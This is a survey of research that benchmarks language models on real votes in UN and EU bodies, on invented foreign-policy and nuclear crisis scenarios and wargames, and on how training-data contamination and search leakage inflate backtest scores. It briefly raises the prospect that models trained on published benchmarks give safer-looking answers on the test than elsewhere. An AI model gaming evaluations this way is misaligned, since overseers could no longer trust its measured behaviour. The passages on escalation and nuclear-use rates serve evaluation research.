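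Choi and colleagues define national bias as a gap between a country's real behaviour and the model's portrayal of it. They don't expect a fair model to treat all countries alike, because countries behave differently. In the voting test, they measured the gap by comparing how often each type of vote appeared in a model's answers with how often it appeared in the record.

Playing the United States, GPT-4o-mini voted for 49 of the 66 failed drafts on average over three runs, compared with 33 in reality. As Russia it voted against 63, compared with 32 in reality, and as China against 46, compared with 12. Russia voted for 32 of the drafts, probably including its own rival texts, but GPT-4o-mini supported only three in that role. Other models made different mistakes. Playing Russia, Qwen2.5-72B opposed only 13 drafts, and Mistral Small abstained on 38, when Russia had abstained on two.

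Matching totals don't guarantee that the individual votes are right, so Choi and colleagues also calculated a *weighted F1*, which averages F1 over the possible answers and, unlike macro F1, gives common answers more weight. The four standard models scored between 0.28 and 0.72, depending on the country. Always voting in favour would score between 0.32 for Russia and 0.46 for France. On China, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.28, which is lower than always voting in favour would score there. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.59 to 0.73 and was the best model on four of the five countries. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning reduces bias, although R1 may also have remembered more of the votes.

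In a later paper, Choi and colleagues turned the comparison into a single bias score on the same 66 drafts. A model gains a point when it predicts a vote in favour and the state voted against, loses a point for the reverse, and gains or loses half a point when an abstention is involved. Added up over all drafts, the score reduces to a simple formula:

score = ½ × [(predicted in favour − actual in favour) − (predicted against − actual against)]

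For GPT-4o-mini as Russia, this is ½ × [(3 − 32) − (63 − 32)], or −30, the published figure. The score therefore depends only on totals, and opposite errors cancel out. A model that got every Russian vote backwards would score zero and look unbiased, because Russia voted in favour and against equally often. Llama 3.3, which scored 1.83 for Russia, did predict many votes correctly, but we can tell this only from its weighted F1 of 0.72.

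In the same paper, Choi and colleagues show models resolutions that passed, tell them falsely that one permanent member vetoed each, and ask which member it was. Three of the four models named Russia most often, one of them for 584 of about 656 texts. GPT-4o-mini most often named the United States, for 394. Choi and colleagues treat any concentration of answers on one country as bias. But a model forced to guess would be right to name the countries that veto most, and Russia and the United States cast about three-quarters of the vetoes in UNSC-Bench. The test seems to measure a model's knowledge of the historical record at least as much as any prejudice.

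They also ran the voting test on the ten elected members that appeared most often. Models again predicted slightly too much support, but without the sharp contrast between Western countries and Russia and China. This is weak evidence because only six of the 206 votes were against.

### Giving the model earlier votes

In the first paper, Choi and colleagues also tried to correct the bias with *retrieval*, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. Their program finds earlier resolutions on similar subjects. The model casts a practice vote on each, then receives the country's actual vote and its ambassador's explanation. It writes notes on its errors, which are added to the prompt for the draft resolution being tested.

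GPT-4o-mini's weighted F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.60 for Britain, from 0.41 to 0.59 for Russia and from 0.28 to 0.44 for China. But Llama 3.3 fell from 0.72 to 0.54 for Russia, and Mistral and Qwen did worse on most countries. Across all 20 combinations of model and country, 8 scores improved and 11 got worse, with an average gain of about 0.005. Choi and colleagues suspect that the longer prompts confused some of the models.

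Retrieval could give away the answer. The Council sometimes votes on two rival drafts in one meeting, and an ambassador who explains a vote on the first may announce how the country will vote on the second. Earlier versions of a draft can reveal almost as much. A diplomat could fairly use any of this material that was available before the vote, so the search only needs to stop at the as-of date. Choi and colleagues describe the retrieved resolutions as "past" ones, but they don't explain in the conference paper how the program enforces this. The mixed results suggest that retrieval didn't reveal most of the answers, because all four models should then have improved. A stricter test would also exclude votes on the same conflict, to show whether the model had learned something general about the country.

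### Votes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament records far more individual votes than the Security Council. Its members answer to national parties and cross-border political groups, so predicting their votes is closer to predicting how legislators vote than how governments do. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) uses 47 prominent votes from 2024, with 27,770 decisions by 710 members. About 77% of those decisions were in favour, 17% were against and 6% were abstentions.

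The team gave each model a persona, a short description of the member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and political group. Official documents were too long for the prompt and press releases mostly covered the benefits, so the team described each proposal using the speeches that the groups' representatives gave before the vote. The speeches were in random order, without the names of speakers or parties.

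The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a weighted F1 of 0.793. Predicting a vote in favour every time would score 0.666 on the same measure, though its macro F1 would be only about 0.29. A small BERT network is a fairer comparison. It classified each group's speech as positive or not and assigned that position to the whole group. It reached 0.762, but had the advantage of using information about which group each speech came from.

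The overall score doesn't show that the model scored highest on the groups where it improved least on a baseline of always predicting a vote in favour. For Renew, a liberal group, its weighted F1 was 0.900, and the baseline's was 0.901. For the far-right Identity and Democracy group, the model scored only 0.529, but the baseline scored 0.135. The model also almost never predicted an abstention. Kreutner and colleagues point out that members may abstain when their party and their group disagree, a conflict that the prompt doesn't describe.

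Party labels accounted for much of the score. A smaller Llama model scored 0.681 when given only a member's name and 0.722 when also given the national party, almost as high as with the full persona. The team also had a model rewrite every speech to argue the opposite side. Without written reasoning, the 70-billion-parameter model's score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753, so it seems to have relied more on who was voting than on the arguments.

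Kreutner and colleagues took more care over memorization than the Council studies did. They chose Llama because its stated training cutoff is earlier than the first vote, on 16 January 2024. Qwen's developers hadn't published a cutoff, but the team considered leakage unlikely because Qwen scored lower than Llama. That argument is weak, since a less able model can still have memorized some results. The small Llama scored low when given only names, which suggests that it had not memorized members' votes, but the team didn't repeat that test on the larger model. They also warn that the training data may include earlier votes on similar proposals.

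Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025), in *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models a speech from the European Parliament and asked them to predict the speaker's vote. Their dataset, EuroParlVote, links about 22,000 speeches to 969 votes and excludes abstentions. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. When the researchers removed the speech and left only the topic and the speaker's gender, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level. The main task therefore mostly tests whether a model can identify a speaker's position from a speech. GPT-4o sometimes got this wrong when a supporter criticised how a policy had worked so far. The 50% result doesn't rule out that the model remembered the votes, because the prompt never named the speaker.

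The 84% also depends on the test set, which Yang and colleagues balanced with 774 votes in favour and 774 against. In their training set, 88% of votes were in favour. GPT-4o's published scores imply that it recognised about 89% of votes in favour and 79% of votes against. At those rates, if 88% of the test votes had been in favour, it would have been right about 88% of the time, the same as always answering "for", and half of its "against" predictions would have been wrong. It would still have identified most of the votes against, while always answering "for" would have identified none.

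Translation also lowered GPT-4o's score, from 84% with the original speeches to 76% with Google Translate's English versions. Kreutner and colleagues used Google Translate for their speeches, so their models may have lost some accuracy in the same way.

### General Assembly votes and trade disputes

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which four models acted as General Assembly delegates on 5,602 recorded votes from 1946 to 2012. The paper measures agreement between models and delegations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Gemini's values were mostly between 0.2 and 0.35, even for the delegations it agreed with most. The analysis looks at which delegations a model resembles, so it is closer to UNSC-Bench's neutral prompt than to a prediction of one government's votes.

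Bodies that decide by consensus, such as the UN climate conferences and the World Trade Organization (WTO), leave few or no votes to predict. *TradeVerse* (Banerjee and Dasgupta, 2026) instead asks models to identify the country defending its policy in each of 1,170 trade concerns that WTO members raised against one another between 1995 and 2026. The country's name is hidden from the models, but the correct answer is on record. Six models were right 81% to 93% of the time. Always answering "the European Union" would be right about 19% of the time.

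Hiding the names of all the other countries made almost no difference. Banerjee and Dasgupta conclude that the models worked from the substance of the dispute, such as the products and legal arguments. But those details can also identify a known case. One record describes a 40% extra tariff on electric cars from China, introduced by presidential decree, and a model trained on text about that tariff could identify the country as Türkiye. When all names were hidden, models were 7 to 17 points more accurate on Western members than on others, and Banerjee and Dasgupta suggest that Western members may appear more often in the training data.

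### How the tests compare

| Test | Material | Base rate | Main score | Check for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNBench voting test (Liang and colleagues) | 17,430 Council votes, 1994–2024 | 98% in favour | Balanced accuracy, macro F1 | Before and after GPT-4o's cutoff, with doubtful counts |
| UNSC-Bench (Nangia and colleagues) | 2,345 votes by permanent members, 1947–2025 | 59% (Russia) to 80% (France) in favour | Macro F1 | None |
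| Rejected drafts (Choi and colleagues) | 330 votes by permanent members, 2013–2024 | 48% (Russia) to 61% (France) in favour | Weighted F1 | None reported |
| European Parliament (Kreutner and colleagues) | 27,770 votes, 2024 | 77% in favour | Weighted F1 | Votes after Llama's stated cutoff; names alone, on a small model |
| EuroParlVote (Yang and colleagues) | 1,548 test votes | 50% in favour by design | Accuracy | None; the run without speeches did not name members |
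| TradeVerse (Banerjee and Dasgupta) | 1,170 trade concerns, 1995–2026 | EU is the answer in 19% | Accuracy | Country names hidden, but not the details of the case |

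## Tests of what models choose when no recorded answer exists

In the tests described so far, a model has to work out what a state did, and researchers check its answer against the record. A government deciding how to vote needs to know what it should do, and the record doesn't show that. For example, France voted for the Hormuz draft in April 2026, but the record doesn't show whether that was the right decision. Governments make mistakes, so a model could predict every vote correctly and still give bad advice.

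When no recorded answer exists, researchers study a model's choices by counting how often it picks each option, comparing its choices with those of states or people, and checking whether it gives the same answer when they repeat or reword the question.

### Four models vote without a country

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had four models vote on 5,555 General Assembly resolutions from 1946 to 2025. All the resolutions were adopted in regular sessions by recorded votes in which states did not all vote the same way. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model. Chupilkin used a neutral prompt that told them to judge each proposal "based only on its substantive content" and answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

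GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5%, Claude 77.8% and DeepSeek 37.8%. The high figures are less surprising given that every text in the set had already won enough votes to pass. Mexico supported 92.6% of the resolutions it voted on, and China 84.8%.

DeepSeek opposed 44.8% of the resolutions, more than it supported, which is harder to explain. Every model given a neutral prompt in UNSC-Bench voted yes on at least 70% of the drafts. Chupilkin collected one answer per resolution, using a single English prompt, so the study can't show whether DeepSeek would oppose as many resolutions if the prompt were worded differently.

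### Why China is nearest on one measure and Russia on the other

Chupilkin compared the models with states in two ways. The first is an agreement score, S. Each vote counts as 1 (for), 0 (abstain) or −1 (against), and N is the number of resolutions on which both the model and the state voted:

S = 1 − [sum of (model's vote − state's vote)²] / 4N

Perfect agreement scores 1, and always voting on opposite sides scores 0. If one of the two always abstains and the other always votes for or against, the score is 0.75.

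The second is an *ideal-point model*, a method that political scientists use to place states on a line according to how they vote. For each voter and each resolution, it assumes a hidden level of support, Z:

Z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the voter's position on the line in that year's session, and ε is random variation. β is how strongly, and in which direction, a voter's position affects its support for that resolution. Two cut-off values for each resolution turn Z into a vote against, an abstention or a vote in favour. Software estimates all these numbers together from the votes of the states and the four language models. If votes on a resolution don't follow the main divide between states, its β is close to zero and the resolution barely affects the estimated positions. Resolutions that return year after year help keep positions comparable over time. Political scientists usually interpret a position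 on this line as closeness to the international order led by the United States.

The table gives each model's support rates for the whole period and its nearest permanent member for 2001–2025. The rates in the third column are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Support: 2,104 texts that the US opposed and China and Russia supported | Support: the other 3,451 texts | Nearest by agreement score | Nearest by ideal point (distance) |
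|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96% | 98% | China (0.893) | Russia (0.248) |
| Gemini | 83% | 92% | China (0.850) | Russia (0.144) |
| Claude | 65% | 86% | China (0.838) | Russia (0.182) |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 39% | France (0.657) | France (0.408) |

The agreement score counts all resolutions equally, so a state that often votes yes, as China does, gets a high score with any model that does too. The ideal-point model gives more weight to resolutions that split states along the main divide, and on those GPT-5, Gemini and Claude are closer to Russia.

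An invented example shows how the ranking can flip. A language model votes for all ten resolutions. China votes for eight and against two, while Russia votes for four, abstains on five and votes against one. The agreement score is 0.80 with China and 0.775 with Russia. But if the five resolutions on which Russia abstained have little to do with the main divide, the ideal-point model gives them almost no weight. That leaves two disagreements with China and one with Russia, so the ideal-point model places the language model nearer to Russia.

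GPT-5's position on the line may reflect little more than how often it answers "support", and neither ranking means that it shares Chinese or Russian aims. A program that always answered "support" would have an agreement score of about 0.984 with GPT-5, judging by GPT-5's vote shares. That is higher than GPT-5's score with any country Chupilkin compared, the closest being Timor-Leste at 0.982.

All four models are farthest from the United States on the ideal-point line. Chupilkin illustrates the gap with the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek supported these resolutions about as often as they supported the others, so their votes depended little on the American position. Claude's support was about 20 points lower on these resolutions, mostly because it abstained more.

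Many of these texts combine a principle few people would reject with commitments a government might oppose. All four models supported a 2024 resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space, which passed 128 to 50. It calls for space to stay peaceful, but its preamble also welcomes a draft treaty introduced by China and Russia. A one-word answer doesn't show whether a model took that clause into account.

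The prompt also included each text's document symbol, title, date and agenda item. Like the dates added in UNBench, these details could help a model recognise a resolution and recall the vote. A symbol such as A/RES/79/21 also shows that the Assembly adopted the text. Chupilkin suggests that models may tend not to reject language an institution has adopted, or may have learned the humanitarian principles common in their training data. Rerunning the test without symbols and dates would show how much recognition affects the results.

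### Invented dilemmas with real countries

Researchers can avoid testing a model on votes it may remember by inventing the decisions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 scenarios written by specialists, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The scenarios refer to "Actor A" and "Actor B", and filling in different countries produced 66,473 multiple-choice questions. Some scenarios fit far more pairs of countries than others, so the team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and the AI company Scale AI, gave every scenario equal weight by averaging the answers within each one first.

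In one scenario, Actor A has declared a border treaty void and Actor B insists that it still applies. The model has to advise Actor A either to accept the border or to rush troops into the disputed area.

The first version of the benchmark tested seven models from 2024, all since replaced. In scenarios with two options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force about 17% of the time and the small Llama 3.1 8B about 45%, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) added an eighth model, DeepSeek V3, which was also among the more escalatory. Among the original seven, differences were statistically significant only in the escalation scenarios. The models were similar on cooperation, which each recommended to the five main countries more than 75% of the time.

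The advice also depended on the country. When given two options, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model did so for China, India or Russia. Jensen and colleagues describe these differences as biases. But the answer to a question such as "How should the United States respond?" may be the model's own recommendation or a description of what the United States usually does, and the results can't be used to tell which.

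The number of options also affected what the models recommended. Gemini was among the more escalatory models when it had two options, but it mostly chose a threat of force when that was added as an option. All the models recommended large interventions less often when a smaller one was available. Llama's 45% therefore applies to a particular set of options and may not hold in an open conversation.

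At least two reviewers checked each scenario for language that favoured one answer. Jensen and colleagues did not report how much the answers changed when they reworded a scenario, and they tested the models only in English.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark from the same two organisations, measures this kind of stability directly. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. Crisis escalation is the subject of 76 scenarios, and 25 each cover arms control, decisions to build nuclear weapons, and efforts to stop other states from building them. Varying the countries and adding framing sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time, for about 380,000 answers in total.

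In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats; every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude never did.

All five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

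| Model | Escalation: all five runs agree | Escalation: nuclear in some runs but not others | Arms control: all five runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 57% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 63% |

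Instability like this is a problem whichever answer is right, because someone who asks once can't know what the model would have recommended on another run. The models ran at a *temperature* of 1, which leaves some randomness in their answers. A lower setting would make the answers more repeatable but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

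The order of the options was another source of noise. In the arms-control scenarios, which had two options, Llama picked whichever came second 65% of the time, which implies that position decided at least 30% of its answers. The options were shuffled at random, so this bias didn't favour either policy overall, but the answers decided by position don't measure Llama's preference on arms control.

To test framing, Jensen and colleagues added sentences warning that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about four points for GPT and GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Changing the country had a larger effect. Across all models, the share was 31% when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be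 reasonable, because nuclear doctrines differ. In a sample of the answers, the researchers often found references to commitments such as China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

A model's caution on one subject didn't carry over to others. Gemini recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but rejected arms-control cooperation 69% of the time. The fixed options may partly explain those rejections. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of prompts, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. The choice between "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" leaves out such conditions, which diplomats routinely negotiate, as Bahrain did with its Hormuz draft.

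### Models and people in the same exercise

Some researchers compare models with people who face the same decisions. In an early example, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play out an invented crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same game. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o, the newest model, on nine. A match means only that the difference in how often the model and the experts chose an action was not statistically significant, which can also happen when the data are noisy.

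The models responded oddly to changes in their instructions. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the briefing included a list of the president's priorities, which put the safety of American service members first and avoiding escalation last. Asking a model to simulate the team's discussion, instead of stating the team's decision directly, also changed how aggressive its choices were. But describing the players as pacifists rather than "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. All three models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

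In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with students at American universities who had taken part in four exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students represented a country or organisation and made an economic, a security and a political decision in each round, each from a menu of three to six options. The wildfire exercise had one round and the others had two. The models received the same background material and menus.

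In the first round, the models chose the same option as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time, over 63 decisions. In the second round, they did so 16% to 33% of the time, over 45 decisions. Choosing at random from menus of three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round results may be no better than guessing.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models update their strategies differently from people as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that the students and the models followed different procedures. The students discussed the results of the first round before making their next choices, and each group decided for only one country. Under the published prompt, one model decides for every country and for both rounds at once.

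It's also hard to tell whether 54% is high or low without knowing how often two groups of students would agree with each other. If two groups made the same choice only half the time, Gemini would have matched the students about as well as another group would.

Models and students both chose harsher actions in the second round, though this could partly be because harsher options were available. The models' explanations still emphasized stability and cooperation, and de-escalation and strategic stability were the main theme in 34% to 38% of them. Someone who read only the explanations might therefore underestimate how severe the recommended actions were. Solopova and colleagues did not report any tests with reworded prompts.

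### Nuclear crises between models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models play against each other, without human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers through 21 crises, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

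At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated the action it had chosen, to imitate accidents.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in these games than in the nuclear benchmark. It used tactical nuclear weapons or escalated further in 64% of its games, but recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its benchmark answers. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of games and the second is a share of answers, and a single game gives a model many chances to use a weapon.

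The rules probably influenced the models' choices as well. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalates further on a turn usually gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. A side that concedes tends to lose territory, and no mediator or treaty can offer it anything in return. The models' refusal to concede may therefore have been a sensible response to the game, and it is weak evidence of how they would advise a government with more options.

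Deadlines seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour substantially. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of the eight with a time limit. Its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond threatening a strategic attack. Payne attributes this mainly to time pressure but acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines. Playing the same crisis with and without a deadline would separate the two explanations. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could also shift the results.

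In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly. They reran an existing wargame in which one small model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted reduced its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero reduced the score by 48%. These figures are rough because they come from ten runs per condition on a single weak model.

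Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words, and the escalation score fell by more than half. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can control escalation with simple instructions. The result is also a reason to distrust any single measure of how escalatory a model is.

### What invented cases gain and lose

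An invented crisis has no outcome that a model could have memorized. Researchers can also change one detail, such as the country or the deadline, and keep everything else the same, whereas a real event happened in only one way. They can test decisions that no government has faced yet, including the most important ones, which everyone hopes to avoid.

But an invented scenario can still resemble a real event so closely that a model could answer by recalling what happened. The country pairs for the border-treaty scenario include Iraq and Iran, and in September 1980 Iraq declared its border agreement with Iran void and invaded within days. In another scenario from the same benchmark, a weaker state's reforms threaten the interests of companies in a stronger one. Its pairs include Guatemala and the United States, and one of the options is to intervene covertly, as the United States did in Guatemala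 in 1954.

Removing the names doesn't fully solve this. Payne modelled the two invented powers on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and their leaders closely resemble Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne argues that the models weren't simply copying the Cold War, because they behaved very differently from one another and used nuclear weapons, which neither superpower did. That is a good argument against the idea that they were replaying the Cuban missile crisis, but they may still have drawn on Cold War strategy books that treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable, a possibility Payne raises.

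Publishing a test also risks letting future models train on it. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their foreign-policy scenarios to keep them out of training data, but they released the whole nuclear benchmark, which lets others check their work. Models trained on the released scenarios, and on articles about which answers people found alarming, may learn to give safer-looking answers on the test without changing how they respond elsewhere.

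Without a recorded outcome to check a model's answer against, one alternative is to judge the answer by a stated norm. In *DiplomacyAgent*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined how models weigh a state's interests against ethical principles on subjects such as human rights and regional conflicts, and found that models could strongly favour interests. But governments disagree about which principles apply and when interests should give way, so someone still has to choose the norm.

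It's also uncertain how closely an invented scenario resembles a real decision. Military officers reviewed some of the nuclear scenarios and judged them all valid, which shows the situations are plausible. But a real adviser can ask for more information, consult allies or suggest a private message to the other side. Jensen and colleagues point out that their multiple-choice format allows none of this and isn't meant to imitate real use. These tests also don't show whether a person would follow the model's advice.

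Expert answers to the same scenarios would provide a partial check. Jensen and colleagues left them out because experts can disagree sharply, so a fair comparison would need many people from varied backgrounds. Measuring that disagreement would still be useful. A model's advice would deserve close scrutiny if it kept recommending an option that nearly all the experts rejected, but its choice would reveal little about its judgment where they were evenly split.

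## Why a model trained after a vote can score too high

A UN vote, unlike an invented crisis, has an outcome that a model may have learned in training. Asking a current model to predict China's vote on the Hormuz draft of April 2026 is a *backtest*, because the vote has already happened. If the model's training data runs past April, the result can enter that data in several ways.

### Four routes from the result to the model

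The simplest reason a model can score too high is that its training data contains the test items. People who build benchmarks often publish the questions and answers online, and developers may then collect them when they gather training data from the web. A survey of the field, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), defines contamination narrowly, as the same item or a reworded copy appearing in both the training data and the test. Developers can search for copies and delete them, but people quickly repost new benchmarks in other repositories, forums and derived datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out.

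A model can also learn how a vote went from the official record. The benchmark's answer comes from a UN document on the public web, so keeping the questions secret doesn't keep the record out of the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that a private test built on public documents is contaminated from the day it is made.

Later news and commentary can reveal the result even if a developer removes every UN document from the training data. An article on shipping insurance from May 2026 might mention in passing that Russia and China had blocked the draft. It shares no wording with the benchmark, so a search for overlapping text won't find it.

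Finally, a model can pick up the answer during the test, from clues in the prompt or in documents it looks up. Chupilkin's prompts gave away a little information this way by including the symbols of adopted resolutions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems, treats leakage through inputs separately from leakage through a model's memory because each needs its own controls.

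| Route | Example for the Hormuz vote | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| The test item | A copy of the benchmark on a code-sharing site | Keeping the test private, or deleting every copy |
| The official record | The verbatim record of the meeting on 7 April | Testing on votes held after the training cutoff |
| Later news and commentary | An article from May that mentions the vetoes | Testing on votes held after the training cutoff |
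| Clues during the test | A web page updated after the vote | Checking the prompts and searching only saved copies of older pages |

Deleting copies of a benchmark from the training data prevents only the first of these kinds of contamination. Angulo and colleagues also list a subtler problem, in which the questions are new but follow a pattern the model has seen many times. General Assembly resolutions that return every year are an example, though it's debatable whether using last year's vote is cheating, since a diplomat would also start from it. Outside coders applied the full list to 41 papers and model reports and found none that dealt with every kind of contamination. This result is rough because the coders often disagreed about how to apply the categories.

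Telling a model to ignore what it learned after the vote doesn't reliably fix the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains that a model can't reliably tell which parts of its knowledge date from before a given day.

### Search results from after the vote

Researchers who let a model search the web usually set a date filter so that it finds only pages from before the event. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this filter on 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, limiting each search to pages from before the question opened. For 41% of the questions, Google still returned at least one page that gave away the answer. DuckDuckGo did so for 55%.

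Some pages had changed since publication, such as a missile database first published in 2017 that included launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with a box of links to recent news, or pages that displayed the wrong date. A page could also reveal an answer by leaving something out. One timeline of US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which settled a question about whether there would be one by 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a search for "jan 6" that was limited to pages from before 2020 but returned results about the events of January 2021. The UN's running list of vetoes could cause the same problem in a test of Council votes.

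El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving an open OpenAI model different sets of pages and comparing its *Brier scores*. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The average was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that gave strong hints or the answer itself. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. Google had returned a page with the answer for all 93 questions in this comparison, so the effect on a typical question would be smaller.

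A researcher can fix this problem by replacing live search with a frozen collection of old pages. What the model remembers from its training data is harder to deal with because it is inside the model.

### Skill, recency and leakage

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) explains how a model's memory affects its score and how far that effect can be measured. The test asks the model to use only what was known on the *as-of date*, such as 6 April 2026, the day before the Hormuz vote, but the model's training cutoff is later, say 30 June.

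Training on text written between those dates gives the model information about the result of the vote, even if the text never includes the benchmark's question, because events after 6 April produced both the result and what people wrote about it. *Temporal leakage* is the difference this text makes to the model's forecasts. In principle, one could measure it by training a second, otherwise identical model without the text and comparing their forecasts, but outsiders can't do that with a commercial model.

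A backtest score therefore has three parts. *Skill* is what the test is meant to measure. *Leakage* comes from memorized outcomes. *Recency* is a model's legitimate advantage on events near its cutoff. The training data of a model with a June 2026 cutoff includes much about the Council that spring, such as who held seats and what China's ambassador said in March. The model should therefore predict votes from that period better than votes from 2027, even if its training data included none of the results.

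The usual check for contamination compares scores on events before and after the training cutoff and treats a drop as a sign of memorization. But recency produces the same drop, so GPT-4o's lower UNBench score on votes held after October 2023 could be due to memorization or recency.

### Four models that failed a test they should have passed

Zhang and Stadie ran the usual check on questions the models could not have memorized. From ForecastBench, a public collection of forecasting questions, they took those from prediction markets and similar sites, which had crowd forecasts made before the outcome. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions settled at least 30 days after its published cutoff. They then split the questions at the middle date and measured how far the model's Brier score beat the crowd's in each half.

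Leakage was impossible, so a sound check should have found no sign of it in any of the five models. But GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and an auditor using this check would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorized answers.

The exception, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited every model to that period, from March to July 2026, all the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. This also makes it unlikely that one of the developers published a cutoff that was much too early, because that model's gap should have persisted. Zhang and Stadie attribute the original gaps to recency. Changes in the kinds of questions or the quality of the crowd could also have contributed, but neither would be leakage.

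Comparing scores before and after a model's training cutoff can also fail to reveal that the model saw the source in training. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) wrote two kinds of questions from the same mathematics and physics papers. When they blanked out words in the abstracts, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points lower on papers from after their cutoffs, and three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower. When they had a language model turn theorems from the papers into multi-step problems, the drop disappeared, and scores were on average 2.2 points higher after the cutoff. The training data was the same for both kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting hid the source from the models. A vote question that quotes a draft word for word might therefore show a drop when a question that summarizes the same draft would not.

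Researchers still use versions of this check. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, plots six models' average scores on all problems from a given year onwards. The curves have no sudden fall, which the paper takes as a sign that no single period of memorized problems drives the scores. But neighbouring points on such a curve share most of their problems, which smooths out any fall. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.744 on one side of the divide and 0.728 on the other, but draws no conclusion because the two groups of questions also differed in other ways.

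### Why more votes would not settle it

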